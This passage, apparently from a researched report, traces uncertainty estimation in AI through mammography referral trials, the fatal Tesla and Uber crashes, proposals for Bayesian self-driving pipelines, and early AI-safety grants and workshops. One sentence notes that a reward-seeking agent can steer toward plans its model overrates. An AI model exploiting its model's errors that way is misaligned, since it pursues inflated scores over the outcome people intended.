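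The referral curves measure accuracy only on the cases the network keeps, so they leave out how well doctors do on the rest. In the 2019 benchmark, the ensemble of dropout networks was right on 92.4% of the half it kept. If a doctor gets 80% of the other, harder half right, overall accuracy is 86.2%, compared with 85.3% for the network alone. The doctor would have read half the photos to raise accuracy by less than one percentage point. The curves also don't measure how long referred patients wait, or whether doctors grow careless about the cases the system has passed.

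### Mammography with real patients

The best clinical evidence comes from breast cancer screening. Christian Leibig later worked at Vara, a Berlin company that makes mammography software. In *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022) proposed decision referral, in which the algorithm handles the examinations it classifies with high confidence and radiologists read the others. On past examinations, this combination did better than either the algorithm or the radiologists alone. Vara's software then went into routine use at 12 German screening sites. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report the results of this study, called PRAIM, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*.

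In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's X-rays. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall her for more tests. Vara's software tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious ones, it had a "safety net". If a radiologist judged such an examination to be clear, an alert showed the suspicious area and asked the radiologist to look again. The software gave no assessment of the examinations in between.

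The software gave advice only where it was confident, and it made no decisions. Radiologists still read every examination, including those tagged "normal", and could reject any alert.

The study covered 119 radiologists and 461,818 women aged 50 to 69 who were screened between July 2021 and February 2023. For 260,739 of the women, at least one of the two radiologists used the software, and the other 201,079 formed the control group. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the software and 38.3 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

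The safety net accounts for part of the gain. Radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and changed their minds on 1,077 of them, and 204 of the women in those cases turned out to have cancer. Radiologists also found cancer in 20 of the 154,891 women in the software group who had a "normal" tag, or about one in 7,700, compared with one in 155 for the whole group.

Eisemann and colleagues also simulated leaving the examinations tagged "normal" unread. Radiologists would have had 56.7% fewer examinations to read, recalls would have fallen by 15.0%, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group. This simulation is the closest the study comes to Gal's idea of a system that decides the easy cases itself. It counts only cancers that someone found, and radiologists may have missed some because the "normal" tag reassured them. They spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged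 examination, compared with 30 seconds on an untagged one without an alert.

The main weakness of the study is that the radiologists chose when to use the software. Some read the "normal" examinations in Vara's viewer and then switched to their old viewer for the rest, partly because it had a better zoom. This made the two groups so different that Eisemann and colleagues had to replace their planned analysis. The replacement gave most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to fall into either group, based on who the radiologists were and whether the software had tagged the examination. Without this adjustment, the recall rate was higher with the software (44.5 per 1,000) than without it (38.4), so the finding that the software did not increase recalls depends on the adjustment. The result held in many alternative analyses, and the researchers found almost no effect when they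 tested a made-up intervention. Some of the researchers, including Leibig, had worked for the company that sells the software.

It is also unclear how many of the additional cancers, about one per 1,000 women, mattered. About 60% of them were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue and in some women never would. It will take two to three years of follow-up to show whether earlier detection prevented later cancers.

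### Is a suspicion score an uncertainty estimate?

Vara's models score each examination from 0 (least suspicious) to 1 (most suspicious). The company set two thresholds on past German data, so that about 60% of examinations would get the "normal" tag and 1.5% would trigger the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues call the score the model's confidence. It expresses predictive uncertainty only in the loosest sense, in that an examination scoring between the thresholds neither gets the tag nor triggers the safety net.

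But the score is the kind of number that Gal and Ghahramani had warned against in 2015. It measures how much an examination looks like cancer, not whether several plausible models would agree. The study describes no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. If a new machine produced images in which tumours looked faint, the score could drop towards 0 and the software would tag those examinations as normal. Leibig had found in 2017 that Monte Carlo dropout worked better than the ordinary network output for referral, but the system that reached patients relies on score thresholds, backed by a radiologist.

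The Swedish MASAI trial is stronger evidence about AI in screening, but it is even further from the original idea of referring uncertain cases. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary double reading or to a procedure in which, according to Lund University, software used a risk score to send each examination to one radiologist or two and marked suspicious findings for them. A score like this ranks women by how likely they are to have cancer, so an examination would score high even if the software predicted a tumour with almost no uncertainty.

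Jessie Gommers and colleagues published the main result in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (2026). Interval cancers are found between screenings, and many are cancers that the screening missed. HealthDay (2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with the software and 1.76 without it, or about 82 women compared with 93. The trial set out to show that the software was no worse, and it did. ecancer reports no rise in false positives, and AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reports a 44% reduction in screen reading. This is good evidence that software can safely decide how much human attention an examination gets, at least in the Swedish programme. No group in the trial used a measure of epistemic uncertainty, so the trial can't show whether one would have helped.

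*Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading* (Ng, Oberije and colleagues, 2023) tested a design in which two radiologists read every case as usual and the software then flagged further cases for review. Because the model doesn't decide which cases the radiologists read, its overconfidence can't cause a miss, but the extra reviews add to their work.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past NHS mammograms, in which the system caught 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader caught 43.7%. The researchers then ran it live at 12 sites on 9,266 cases, without letting it affect anyone's care. The live data differed enough from the earlier data that they had to recalibrate the system's thresholds, and they concluded that hospitals would need to monitor such a system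 for as long as they used it.

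## What did the argument from self-driving cars claim, and did crashes bear it out?

Software in a self-driving car turns camera images into steering and braking within a fraction of a second, and nobody checks the steps in between. A doctor, by contrast, can usually take time to review a doubtful result from a diagnostic system. McAllister, Gal, Kendall and colleagues (2017) therefore argued in *Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that every part of the driving software should report how unsure it is. They proposed doing this with Bayesian deep learning, a family of methods that includes Monte Carlo dropout.

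### One best guess after another

The software in most self-driving cars is a chain of components. A perception component works out where the car is and what surrounds it, a prediction component forecasts what other road users will do, and a decision component plans the car's movements. If each component passes on only its best guess, the next one treats a mistake as a fact. If three components are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time.

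McAllister and colleagues wanted every component to take in and output probability distributions, so that the decision layer could consider the consequences of plausible mistakes by earlier components. In their example, a self-driving car approaches a junction where an oncoming car is about to turn across its path. The perception layer detects the oncoming car but misses that its indicator is flashing and that it is in the turning lane. A conventional system would predict that the other car will go straight on. A Bayesian system might make the same mistakes, but it would pass on its uncertainty, and the car could slow down.

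In an example with invented numbers, 90% of oncoming cars with a flashing indicator turn, and 5% of those without one do. The loss is 10 units for slowing down, because of the delay and the risk of being hit from behind, and 100 units for driving on if the other car turns. The self-driving car should therefore slow down whenever the chance of a turn is above 10%.

| What the perception layer passes on | Chance that the other car turns | Expected cost of driving on | Decision |
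|---|---|---|---|
| "Indicator off" | 5% | 5 | Drive on |
| 70% off, 30% flashing | 0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 5% = 30.5% | 30.5 | Slow down |
| 99% off, 1% flashing | 0.01 × 90% + 0.99 × 5% = 5.9% | 5.9 | Drive on |

In the first row, the prediction layer calculates a probability but can't recover the uncertainty that the perception layer left out. In the third row, the perception layer passes on a full distribution, but the car still drives on because the network assigns a high probability to the wrong indicator state. The car slows down only if the network assigns "flashing" a probability of at least 6%. The argument therefore depends on the perception layer's uncertainty being high when its output is wrong, which Gal also assumed in his thesis.

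Caution also has a price. If the 30.5% is accurate, the car slows down unnecessarily about seven times out of ten in such situations.

### What the proposal left open

McAllister and colleagues preferred Bayesian networks to ensembles, arguing that an ensemble's uncertainties can't necessarily be combined meaningfully along a chain of components. This is a weak objection to deep ensembles, because their averaged probabilities would fit into the calculation above as easily as those from dropout.

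The open problems they listed are more serious. A system can pass on uncertainty by sending many samples from each layer to the next, but this is hard to do in real time, and nobody had found a compact way to represent epistemic uncertainty. As far as they knew, nobody had studied how a prediction layer should handle uncertain input. The available approximations could also underestimate uncertainty, and errors from several of them might accumulate.

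Too much uncertainty would also be a problem. A forecast three to ten seconds ahead might give every part of the road a non-negligible chance of being occupied, and a car designed only to avoid collisions would then never move. McAllister and colleagues suggested forecasting other people's movements jointly with the car's own decisions, since a driver who sees the car merging will often make room.

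The paper contains no driving test. Its evidence that its uncertainty estimates work consists of sample images from prototypes. In one, a system that judges depth from two cameras misjudges the depth of a red car's reflective window and reports high uncertainty there. That is encouraging, but it is one image, and the researchers chose it.

### Florida, May 2016

The only real accident the paper discusses is the white-trailer crash from Gal's thesis. McAllister and colleagues also blamed a perception component that mistook the trailer for bright sky. They wrote that the error reached the motion planner and caused the first death involving an assisted driving system. They cited the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator.

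The explanation first came from Tesla, the car's manufacturer. The Next Web (2016) quoted a blog post in which the company said that neither the driver nor Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, had "noticed the white side of the tractor trailer against a brightly lit sky". The Senate Commerce Committee also attributed the explanation to Tesla in *Thune Seeks Answers from Elon Musk on Autopilot Technology*.

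The official investigations describe a different fault. The car, a Tesla Model S, was travelling at 74 mph on a highway near Williston, Florida, with Autopilot steering and controlling its speed, when an oncoming truck turned left across its path. The car went under the trailer, which sheared off its roof and killed the driver.

NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017), the report that closed the regulator's investigation, found no defect because Tesla had designed the automatic brakes to prevent rear-end collisions. The camera software had learned to recognise vehicles from many images of their rears, so the side of a trailer was not a "true" target for it. The radar was designed to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the brakes came on only if camera and radar agreed. The report does not mention the colour of the trailer or the sky.

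This was normal for the industry. NHTSA asked a dozen manufacturers, and none said that its automatic brakes were designed for crossing traffic. On a test track, neither a Tesla nor a Mercedes responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle in the two crossing scenarios.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, reached the same conclusion in *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017). It found that Tesla's system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". The car's data contained no sign that it had detected the trailer. A witness driving behind the truck said that sun glare was not a problem. The images recovered from the car's camera came from an earlier, unrelated event, so investigators could not see what it had recorded of the trailer. Tesla's explanation could therefore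 be partly true, but the system was not built to brake for a darker trailer either.

Neither report describes an uncertainty estimate. The trailer resembles the cat on the dog-breed website, and a good measure of epistemic uncertainty might have flagged it. There is reason for doubt, though, because the retina networks gave confident diagnoses for some photos of everyday objects.

But an uncertainty estimate alone would not have stopped the car. It would also have needed a rule to slow down or sound an alarm when the camera's uncertainty was high, even without confirmation from the radar. Manufacturers had reasons not to add one. NHTSA noted that they design these classifiers to avoid braking for hazards that aren't there.

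Gal suggested an alarm for the driver. The truck had been visible for at least seven seconds by NHTSA's estimate, and for up to 10.4 by the NTSB's, but the driver did nothing. If he needed 1.5 seconds to look up and brake, and the car then slowed by 7 metres per second every second, an alarm four seconds before the collision would have given him just enough time to stop. With an alarm two seconds before, he would still have been travelling at about 66 mph when he hit the truck.

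The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to give way and to the Tesla driver's inattention, which it blamed on overreliance on automation. Autopilot was active for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car detected the Tesla driver's hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Tesla's design contributed by allowing this. The NTSB gave nearly the same explanation for a crash at Delray Beach, Florida, in which another Tesla went under a semitrailer, killing the Tesla's driver. So in Florida the human supervision meant to catch the machine's errors had failed too.

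### Tempe, March 2018

The second crash seems to fit McAllister and colleagues' argument much better than the first did. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with its own automated driving system, and an employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise it.

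The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the crash and tracked her until impact.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | Not in the car's path |
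| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | Not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | Not in the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the next lane | Not in the car's path |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | Not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | Not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary | Partly in the car's path; the car plans to steer around her |
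| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane | Fully in the car's path; emergency |

Two design rules made the changing labels dangerous. When an object's classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions, and it treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The woman walked steadily across the road, but the software discarded her path with each new label, so it could not detect that she was moving sideways into the car's lane.

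The system generated several possible paths for each object, so it considered some uncertainty about movement, but it made no allowance for doubt about the label. The NTSB's report doesn't describe an uncertainty estimate or indicate whether the classifier produced probabilities that later stages ignored. Still, a label that changes several times in about three seconds is itself crude evidence of uncertainty. The software didn't use that evidence, and it discarded good information about the woman's position each time the label changed.

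This fits the claim of McAllister and colleagues that a perception layer should pass on probabilities instead of a single label. Doing so might still not have prevented the crash. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, the software predicted a path that missed the car for every label it considered. Averaging over those predictions, with weights of, say, 40% "vehicle", 30% "bicycle" and 30% "other", would also have given no collision.

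A distribution over object classes would have helped only if it had given some weight to "pedestrian" and the prediction layer had then treated her crossing as possible. The NTSB found that the design did not include jaywalking pedestrians, which is an example of the realizability problem. The software could have used her observed speed to predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

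Uber's repairs were simpler than a Bayesian pipeline, and none of the technical changes that the NTSB lists is an uncertainty estimate. The new software kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing mid-block. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided her. Because Uber ran the simulation itself, on an accident it already knew about, the result is weak evidence of how the software would handle other unusual cases.

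### The cost of false alarms

Uber's software also suppressed braking for one second if avoiding a collision required braking harder than a set limit. During that second, it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the software did not alert the operator. If braking within the limit could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually. It was not designed to brake as hard as it could just to make the impact less severe.

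In Tempe, the software suppressed braking for one second, from 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before impact. By a rough calculation from the limits in the report, the car needed about 42 metres to stop from 45 mph, a distance it covered in a little over two seconds. Ordinary automatic braking would therefore have been enough if it had started within about three and a half seconds of the software first detecting the woman. The software did not recognise an emergency until after that period.

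Uber said it had introduced the delay because of false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The worry is reasonable. If a car meets 10,000 harmless objects for every real hazard and wrongly brakes for one harmless object in 1,000, it will make ten unnecessary emergency stops for every necessary one, and each could cause a crash behind it.

An uncertainty estimate could be very valuable here if it separated real hazards from false ones, because the car could then brake sooner without braking more often. But if the estimate is also high for many harmless objects, the designers still have to choose between braking constantly and missing people.

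After the crash, Uber removed the suppression and let the car brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. Uber reported no increase in false emergency stops. By then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so the result doesn't show that the trade-off has disappeared at higher speeds.

### A few seconds to take over

The operator in Tempe was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, and looked up about one second before impact. The alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact. She took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact and braked 0.7 seconds after. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It called the operator's distraction a typical effect of "automation complacency", which is closely related to automation bias.

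The speed at which crashes develop is a problem for any plan in which a car asks a person for help. In its review of other Tesla crashes, NHTSA found that most had developed in less than three or four seconds. It also cited a General Motors study of drivers using similar systems, in which most glances away from the road lasted three seconds or less. A driver who looks away for three seconds at the wrong moment may therefore miss the whole event.

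Sensor range also limits how much warning a driver can get. McAllister and colleagues gave lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, a typical range of about 100 metres. A car moving at 30 metres per second (67 mph) covers that in 3.3 seconds. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 45 metres before braking, and braking at 7 metres per second squared takes another 64, for a total of 109 metres. An alarm that sounds the moment an obstacle comes into range is therefore too late for the driver to stop. A car that brakes by itself needs only the 64 metres.

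This favours McAllister and colleagues' main idea, that a car should drive more cautiously when it is uncertain, over their other suggestion, an alarm that tells a passenger to take control when the car doesn't know what to do. At speed, only caution can work against a sudden obstacle. If the car slows from 67 mph to 45 mph because it can't identify something ahead, it needs about 29 metres to brake to a stop instead of 64, and its sensors have more time to identify the object.

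Handing control to the operator works better when the car can predict well in advance that it will need help. Uber's system warned the operator before the car left the mapped area. If she didn't respond, it warned her again and began to slow the car. These warnings depended on a map, not on the network's uncertainty about what the sensors detected.

After the crashes, both companies changed how they monitored the human supervisor. Tesla shortened how long drivers could keep their hands off the wheel before a warning, and made its steering feature unavailable after three alerts in one trip. Uber put a second person back in each test car, and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds. These measures track the person's attention and may make a handover more likely to succeed, but they don't warn the person when the software is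 likely to fail.

### Experiments with uncertainty at the wheel

While the full Bayesian pipeline was still only a proposal, other researchers had begun to build uncertainty into smaller driving systems. *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) studied a robot that learns to move through an unknown environment. The robot has to experience some collisions to learn what leads to them, so it should have them at low speed. The method estimates the probability of a collision and the uncertainty of that estimate, and penalizes actions based on both.

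A simple invented version shows the effect. Let the robot's estimated risk be

risk = estimated probability of collision + 2 × standard deviation of the estimate

and let it travel more slowly as the risk rises. In a corridor it knows well, the estimate might be 5% with a standard deviation of 1%, which gives a risk of 7%. In a new corridor, the estimate might also be 5%, but with a standard deviation of 15%, which gives 35%. A robot that looked only at the probability would drive equally fast in both.

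Kahn and colleagues tested their method on a simulated and a real quadrotor (a small drone with four rotors) and on a real radio-controlled car. They reported that the robots moved cautiously in unfamiliar surroundings, sped up where they were confident, and had few dangerous collisions during training. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to what McAllister and colleagues wanted from a decision layer, because the uncertainty directly changes the machine's behaviour and nobody has to react to an alarm. The test conditions were still very different from city traffic, where obstacles move and have intentions of their own.

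Other researchers worked on *end-to-end* driving, in which a single network turns camera images into driving commands. Such a network often learns by imitating a human driver, and its own errors can then cause distributional shift. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the training images rarely show the road from near the edge. Once the network drifts a little, it receives images unlike most of those it trained on and may drift further. If it has a 1% chance of straying at each decision and makes ten decisions a second, it has a 63% chance of straying at least once within ten seconds.

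An existing method, DAgger, deals with this by collecting training examples from the learner's own driving as well as the expert's, so the expert must keep supplying the right action. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed an extension, SafeDAgger, that asks the expert less often. In a car racing simulator, it needed fewer queries than DAgger and learned significantly faster. They suspected that the method was in effect showing the network training examples in a helpful order. *Sample Efficient Interactive End-to-End Deep Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2020) reported a more selective version that needed fewer examples than SafeDAgger.

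If the network asks an expert for help during training, the expert doesn't have to respond within a few seconds, at least in a simulator, where a late answer hurts nobody. But the expert can only correct the network in situations that come up during training, which may not include a woman pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal, 2018) studied uncertainty as an early warning while the car is driving. *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End-to-End Control* (2018) used a form of dropout to estimate how unsure a network is about its driving commands, and proposed an adjustable scheme that combines the network's control with a person's. Sharing control could make the handover to a person less abrupt than an alarm would. But it requires an attentive person with their hands on the wheel,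 and neither car in the two fatal crashes had one.

### What rules and research kept

When the NTSB adopted its report on the Tempe crash in November 2019, NHTSA had no mandatory safety standards for automated driving systems and had proposed no tests of their minimum performance. So no US federal standard required a car to estimate its uncertainty or specified what it should do when the estimate was high.

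NHTSA's 2017 guidance named 12 safety elements and encouraged developers to work out a process for meeting the goals of each. According to the NTSB, it gave little specific information on how to do so and no means of judging the result. Developers could publish a safety self-assessment if they wished, and Uber did so in November 2018, eight months after the crash. The NTSB criticized Uber mainly for its management. It found that the company had not adequately handled the risk from limitations it should have expected, including the software's inability to classify the woman and predict her path. It also found that Uber had switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them.

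Later researchers still saw errors in early components as a cause of crashes. A survey, *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023), names mistakes by lower-level components as one of the main causes of crashes in vehicles controlled by deep learning, and it describes both Gal's thesis and the Bayesian pipeline as ways to account for uncertainty. It also says that assuring safety in every possible driving situation was still a very active area of research. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) still cites the 2017 proposal, along with the early work on dropout and Bayesian networks.

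## How did workshops and grants build a community around the idea?

Regulators set no standard for uncertainty estimates, but two funders paid researchers to build systems that detect their own failures, and some of those researchers started a series of workshops on the subject.

### The first grants

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies. It organised the conference of January 2015 that led to the open letter on robust and beneficial AI, and Elon Musk then gave it $10 million for research. In *And the winners are…*, Tegmark (2015) announced that FLI had chosen 37 teams from almost 300 proposals and would award them about $7 million. The Future of Life Institute's *2015 Annual Report* (2016) lists four projects that dealt directly with systems that don't know when they are wrong:

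| Researcher | Project | Amount | Stated aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percy Liang, Stanford | Predictable AI via Failure Detection and Robustness | $255,160 | Train models that suit a whole range of settings, detect when their assumptions fail, and then fall back on something reasonable |
| Thomas Dietterich, Oregon State | Robust and Transparent Artificial Intelligence Via Anomaly Detection and Explanation | $200,000 | Detect unexpected changes in the world, act cautiously and turn to people for help |
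| Brian Ziebart, University of Illinois at Chicago | Towards Safer Inductive Learning | $134,247 | Prepare for the worst future data that past observations allow |
| Fuxin Li, Georgia Tech | Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong | $121,642 | Give a robot confidence estimates that stop it making a dangerous move |

The four grants total $711,049, about a tenth of the programme's funding. FLI gave $1.5 million to a planned Oxford-Cambridge centre for AI policy, and the other teams worked on subjects such as machine ethics, weapons, software verification and the economy. Predictive uncertainty was therefore a minor part of the programme, although Liang's grant was the third largest for a single research project.

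The proposals describe much the same fault. In the summaries FLI published in *$11M AI safety research program launched*, Liang wrote that most systems "will happily continue to predict and act" on inputs completely outside their scope. Ziebart complained that statistical models tend to become more certain in unfamiliar situations, whereas people become less certain, and he blamed the assumption that future data will resemble past data.

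Dietterich, who was president of the main professional association for AI researchers, placed the problem in the history of the field. Early AI dealt with "known knowns" such as chess, where the program has complete information. From the 1980s, researchers used probabilities to handle "known unknowns". He wanted to work on "unknown unknowns", which a system's designers have not anticipated. On the dog-breed website, doubt about whether a photo shows a whippet or a greyhound is a known unknown, and the cat is an unknown unknown. Dietterich wanted a system to rule out unsafe actions before choosing the most useful of the rest.

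### What the researchers did with the money

In *Alternative Specifications in Machine Learning*, Liang, Steinhardt and Khani (2016) questioned the field's usual goal of low average error. They pointed out that a system that is wrong on 1% of inputs may encounter those inputs far more than 1% of the time. An agent seeking the highest reward can steer itself toward them, and an adversary can look for them. For example, if an agent scores 1,000 plans and the model badly overrates ten of them, the agent will probably choose one of those ten.

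They proposed that a model should either give the correct answer or say "don't know", as in KWIK learning. The task was to translate questions such as "What is the population of Texas?" into formal queries. Infinitely many models could fit the training examples, so the program couldn't check them all. Instead, it picked two of them at random and answered only if they agreed.

The road example from KWIK learning shows why two random choices of weights can be enough. The known costs of two roads show that the first weight is 1 and the other two add up to 2, but not what each of those two is. Two random choices that fit these costs might be (1, 0.3, 1.7) and (1, 1.6, 0.4). Both give a road with features (0, 1, 1) a cost of 2, so the program predicts 2. For a road with features (0, 0, 1), they give 1.7 and 0.4, so it outputs "don't know". When the data don't determine a cost, two random choices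 will almost never agree on it.

The method never gives a wrong answer, provided that some model in the family makes no errors. Liang and colleagues ended by asking whether they could weaken this realizability assumption. According to Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Percy Liang*, the method worked on a standard set of questions about US geography. The grant also supported Steinhardt and Liang's work on estimating a model's error rate without labels, a problem that appears in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

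Dietterich's team tested conformal prediction on the kind of unfamiliar case that Taylor and colleagues had said its guarantee does not cover. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Thomas Dietterich*, reports that the method was as accurate as promised on familiar categories. On objects from new categories, a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) became very confident that they belonged to categories in its training data, and its confidence grew as the amount of training data increased. A neural network trained on CIFAR-10 photos did something similar with small pictures from the computer game NetHack.

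This evidence is useful because it means collecting more of the same data can make the problem worse. Kumar calls the random forest's results "terrible" but gives no error rates, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

The team then worked on detecting new categories with a guarantee. An algorithm gives each object an anomaly score and raises an alarm above some threshold. The difficulty is choosing the threshold, since nobody has labelled examples of every strange thing a car might meet. Dietterich's solution needs a large unlabelled sample, for example from cars on roads around the world, and an estimate of the share of new objects in it. Call that share α. If K is the proportion of familiar objects that set off the alarm, N the proportion of new ones that do, and S the proportion of the whole sample, then

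S = (1 − α) × K + α × N

Engineers can measure K on the labelled training data and S on the sample, then solve for N. In an invented example where α is 10%, K is 20% and S is 27.9%, N is (27.9 − 18) / 10 = 99%. The alarm would catch 99% of new objects but also go off for 20% of familiar ones.

If the engineers overestimate α, the calculated value of N is too low, so they set a stricter threshold than they need. This is safe but causes more false alarms. If they underestimate α, the guarantee fails. The team presented the method in 2018 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Dietterich called it a guarantee "with high probability". The guarantee also depends on the sample being representative of what the cars will meet later.

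Ziebart's project moved further from its original aim. *How AI Handles Uncertainty* (Davey, 2018) describes his example of an object detector that is right 80% of the time by day and 40% on a rainy night, but equally confident in both. Ziebart proposed training detectors on ambiguous data. If ten people draw a box around the same half-hidden person, they will probably draw ten different boxes, and the detector should learn to expect that. He reported beating the best competing method by over 16% on an ImageNet task. That figure measures how well the detector finds objects, and doesn't show that it is less confident when it is wrong, which was the problem he had set out to fix.

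### A larger grant, and doubts about the first ones

Open Philanthropy, a foundation, had added $1,186,000 to FLI's programme because it thought there were more good proposals than the programme could fund. In May 2017 it granted Stanford $1,337,600 over four years to support Percy Liang and about three graduate students (Open Philanthropy, *Stanford University — Support for Percy Liang*, 2017). This was more than five times Liang's FLI grant.

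Open Philanthropy said it supported leading AI researchers in this way to train younger researchers, make progress on technical problems and establish AI safety as a field. Liang expected to choose among four topics: "knowing what you don't know", resistance to adversarial attacks, verifying that software does what it should, and giving systems their goals in ordinary language. He thought researchers could test progress on these topics by experiment. He also thought the principles were reasonably likely to help with catastrophic risks, though that would be much harder to check.

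Liang planned to spend about 20% of his research time on the funded work. The foundation disagreed with him about which problems mattered most, but preferred to leave the agenda open and discuss it with him regularly. The grant is therefore good evidence that the foundation trusted Liang and wanted more students in the field, but only weak evidence that it believed in uncertainty estimates in particular.

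By then, Open Philanthropy had also reviewed the FLI programme after a year and a half. FLI counted 43 peer-reviewed papers and 87 workshops that grantees organised or attended. These totals cover all 37 teams, so they don't measure interest in uncertainty. Open Philanthropy found the programme's effect on the field hard to assess, and had become more worried about proposals that "nominally address" safety while the researchers carry on with other work.

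It didn't identify any such project, and the distinction is hard to make. Dietterich's team spent part of its first year rebuilding its existing benchmarks for anomaly detection, partly because reviewers had criticised an earlier draft. That looks like ordinary research under a new heading. But the team also ran the test on new categories, and it developed new algorithms because the results were bad.

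The review also mentions an effect outside the programme. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the 2015 research priorities, pressed for wording like FLI's in a call for proposals from the US National Science Foundation. The call's title included the phrase "Self-Monitoring and Self-Assessing Intelligent Systems".

A few people connected the research agendas to the funding. Dario Amodei sat on FLI's review panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued for 11 proposals in the first round, of which ten went forward and four won grants. A year later he was first author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". Daniel Dewey, another author of the 2015 priorities, helped FLI run the programme, then joined Open Philanthropy and investigated the grant to Liang. Jacob Steinhardt worked with Liang at Stanford, advised Open Philanthropy and was one of Amodei's co-authors. These connections helped the idea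 spread quickly, but they also mean that the support of several institutions partly reflects the judgement of the same few people.

### Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild

Steinhardt also organised the workshops. In April 2016 he posted the call for papers for the first one, *CfP* (2016), which asked how anyone can be confident that a system that worked well in the past will do so on new inputs. *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* met three times, always alongside a major conference:

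| Conference | Date | Organisers |
|---|---|---|
| ICML, New York | 23 June 2016 | Steinhardt, Liang, Dietterich, Adrian Weller (Cambridge), Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor (both MIRI) |
| NIPS, Barcelona (the conference now called NeurIPS) | 9 December 2016 | Steinhardt, Liang, Weller, Dylan Hadfield-Menell (Berkeley), David Duvenaud (Toronto) |
| ICML | 11 August 2017 | Weller, with "Dylan", "Jacob" and "Smitha", presumably Hadfield-Menell, Steinhardt and Smitha Milli |

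All six organisers of the first workshop had some connection with FLI's grants. Steinhardt, Liang, Dietterich and Weller had each won one, although Steinhardt's paid for a summer school. MIRI had received $250,000 for a project on aligning superintelligent systems with human interests. FLI's grant programme also helped pay for the workshop, which Open Philanthropy thought had been good for the field.

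No one from MIRI appears among the organisers after June 2016. The new organisers included Hadfield-Menell, whose off-switch game dealt with uncertainty about what people want. The call for the NIPS workshop included the question of how a system should act when it is uncertain about its value function, the measure of how good an outcome is. Researchers could therefore submit papers on misread scans or misunderstood preferences to the same meeting.

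The first workshop covered much more than uncertainty. Liang and Dietterich's grant reports mention four main questions:

- how to estimate the effects of a cause from different kinds of data
- how to make classifiers withstand attacks
- how to train agents that take account of risk when their models may be wrong
- how to guarantee that an agent's behaviour meets a formal specification

The participants also discussed red teams, groups that deliberately try to make a system fail. None of the four questions is about whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Both men thought a research community was "coalescing nicely" around the questions, though as organisers they were not neutral.

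The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that co-sponsored the Barcelona workshop, counted 29 papers there. The talks were again varied, and included Martin Zinkevich's *Rules for Reliable Machine Learning* (2016) and Octavian Suciu's *Summoning Demons* (2016), which was about exploitable software bugs.

### From monitoring to awareness

The first call had three themes. Robustness meant coping with new or hostile inputs, adaptation meant detecting and adjusting to changes in the environment, and monitoring meant helping people to judge "for themselves" whether a system still worked well and to intervene if it didn't. The list of themes then changed with each edition:

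| Theme | ICML, June 2016 | NIPS, December 2016 | ICML, August 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Main theme | Main theme | Main theme |
| Adaptation | Main theme | Main theme | Main theme |
| Awareness | Questions under other themes | Main theme | Main theme |
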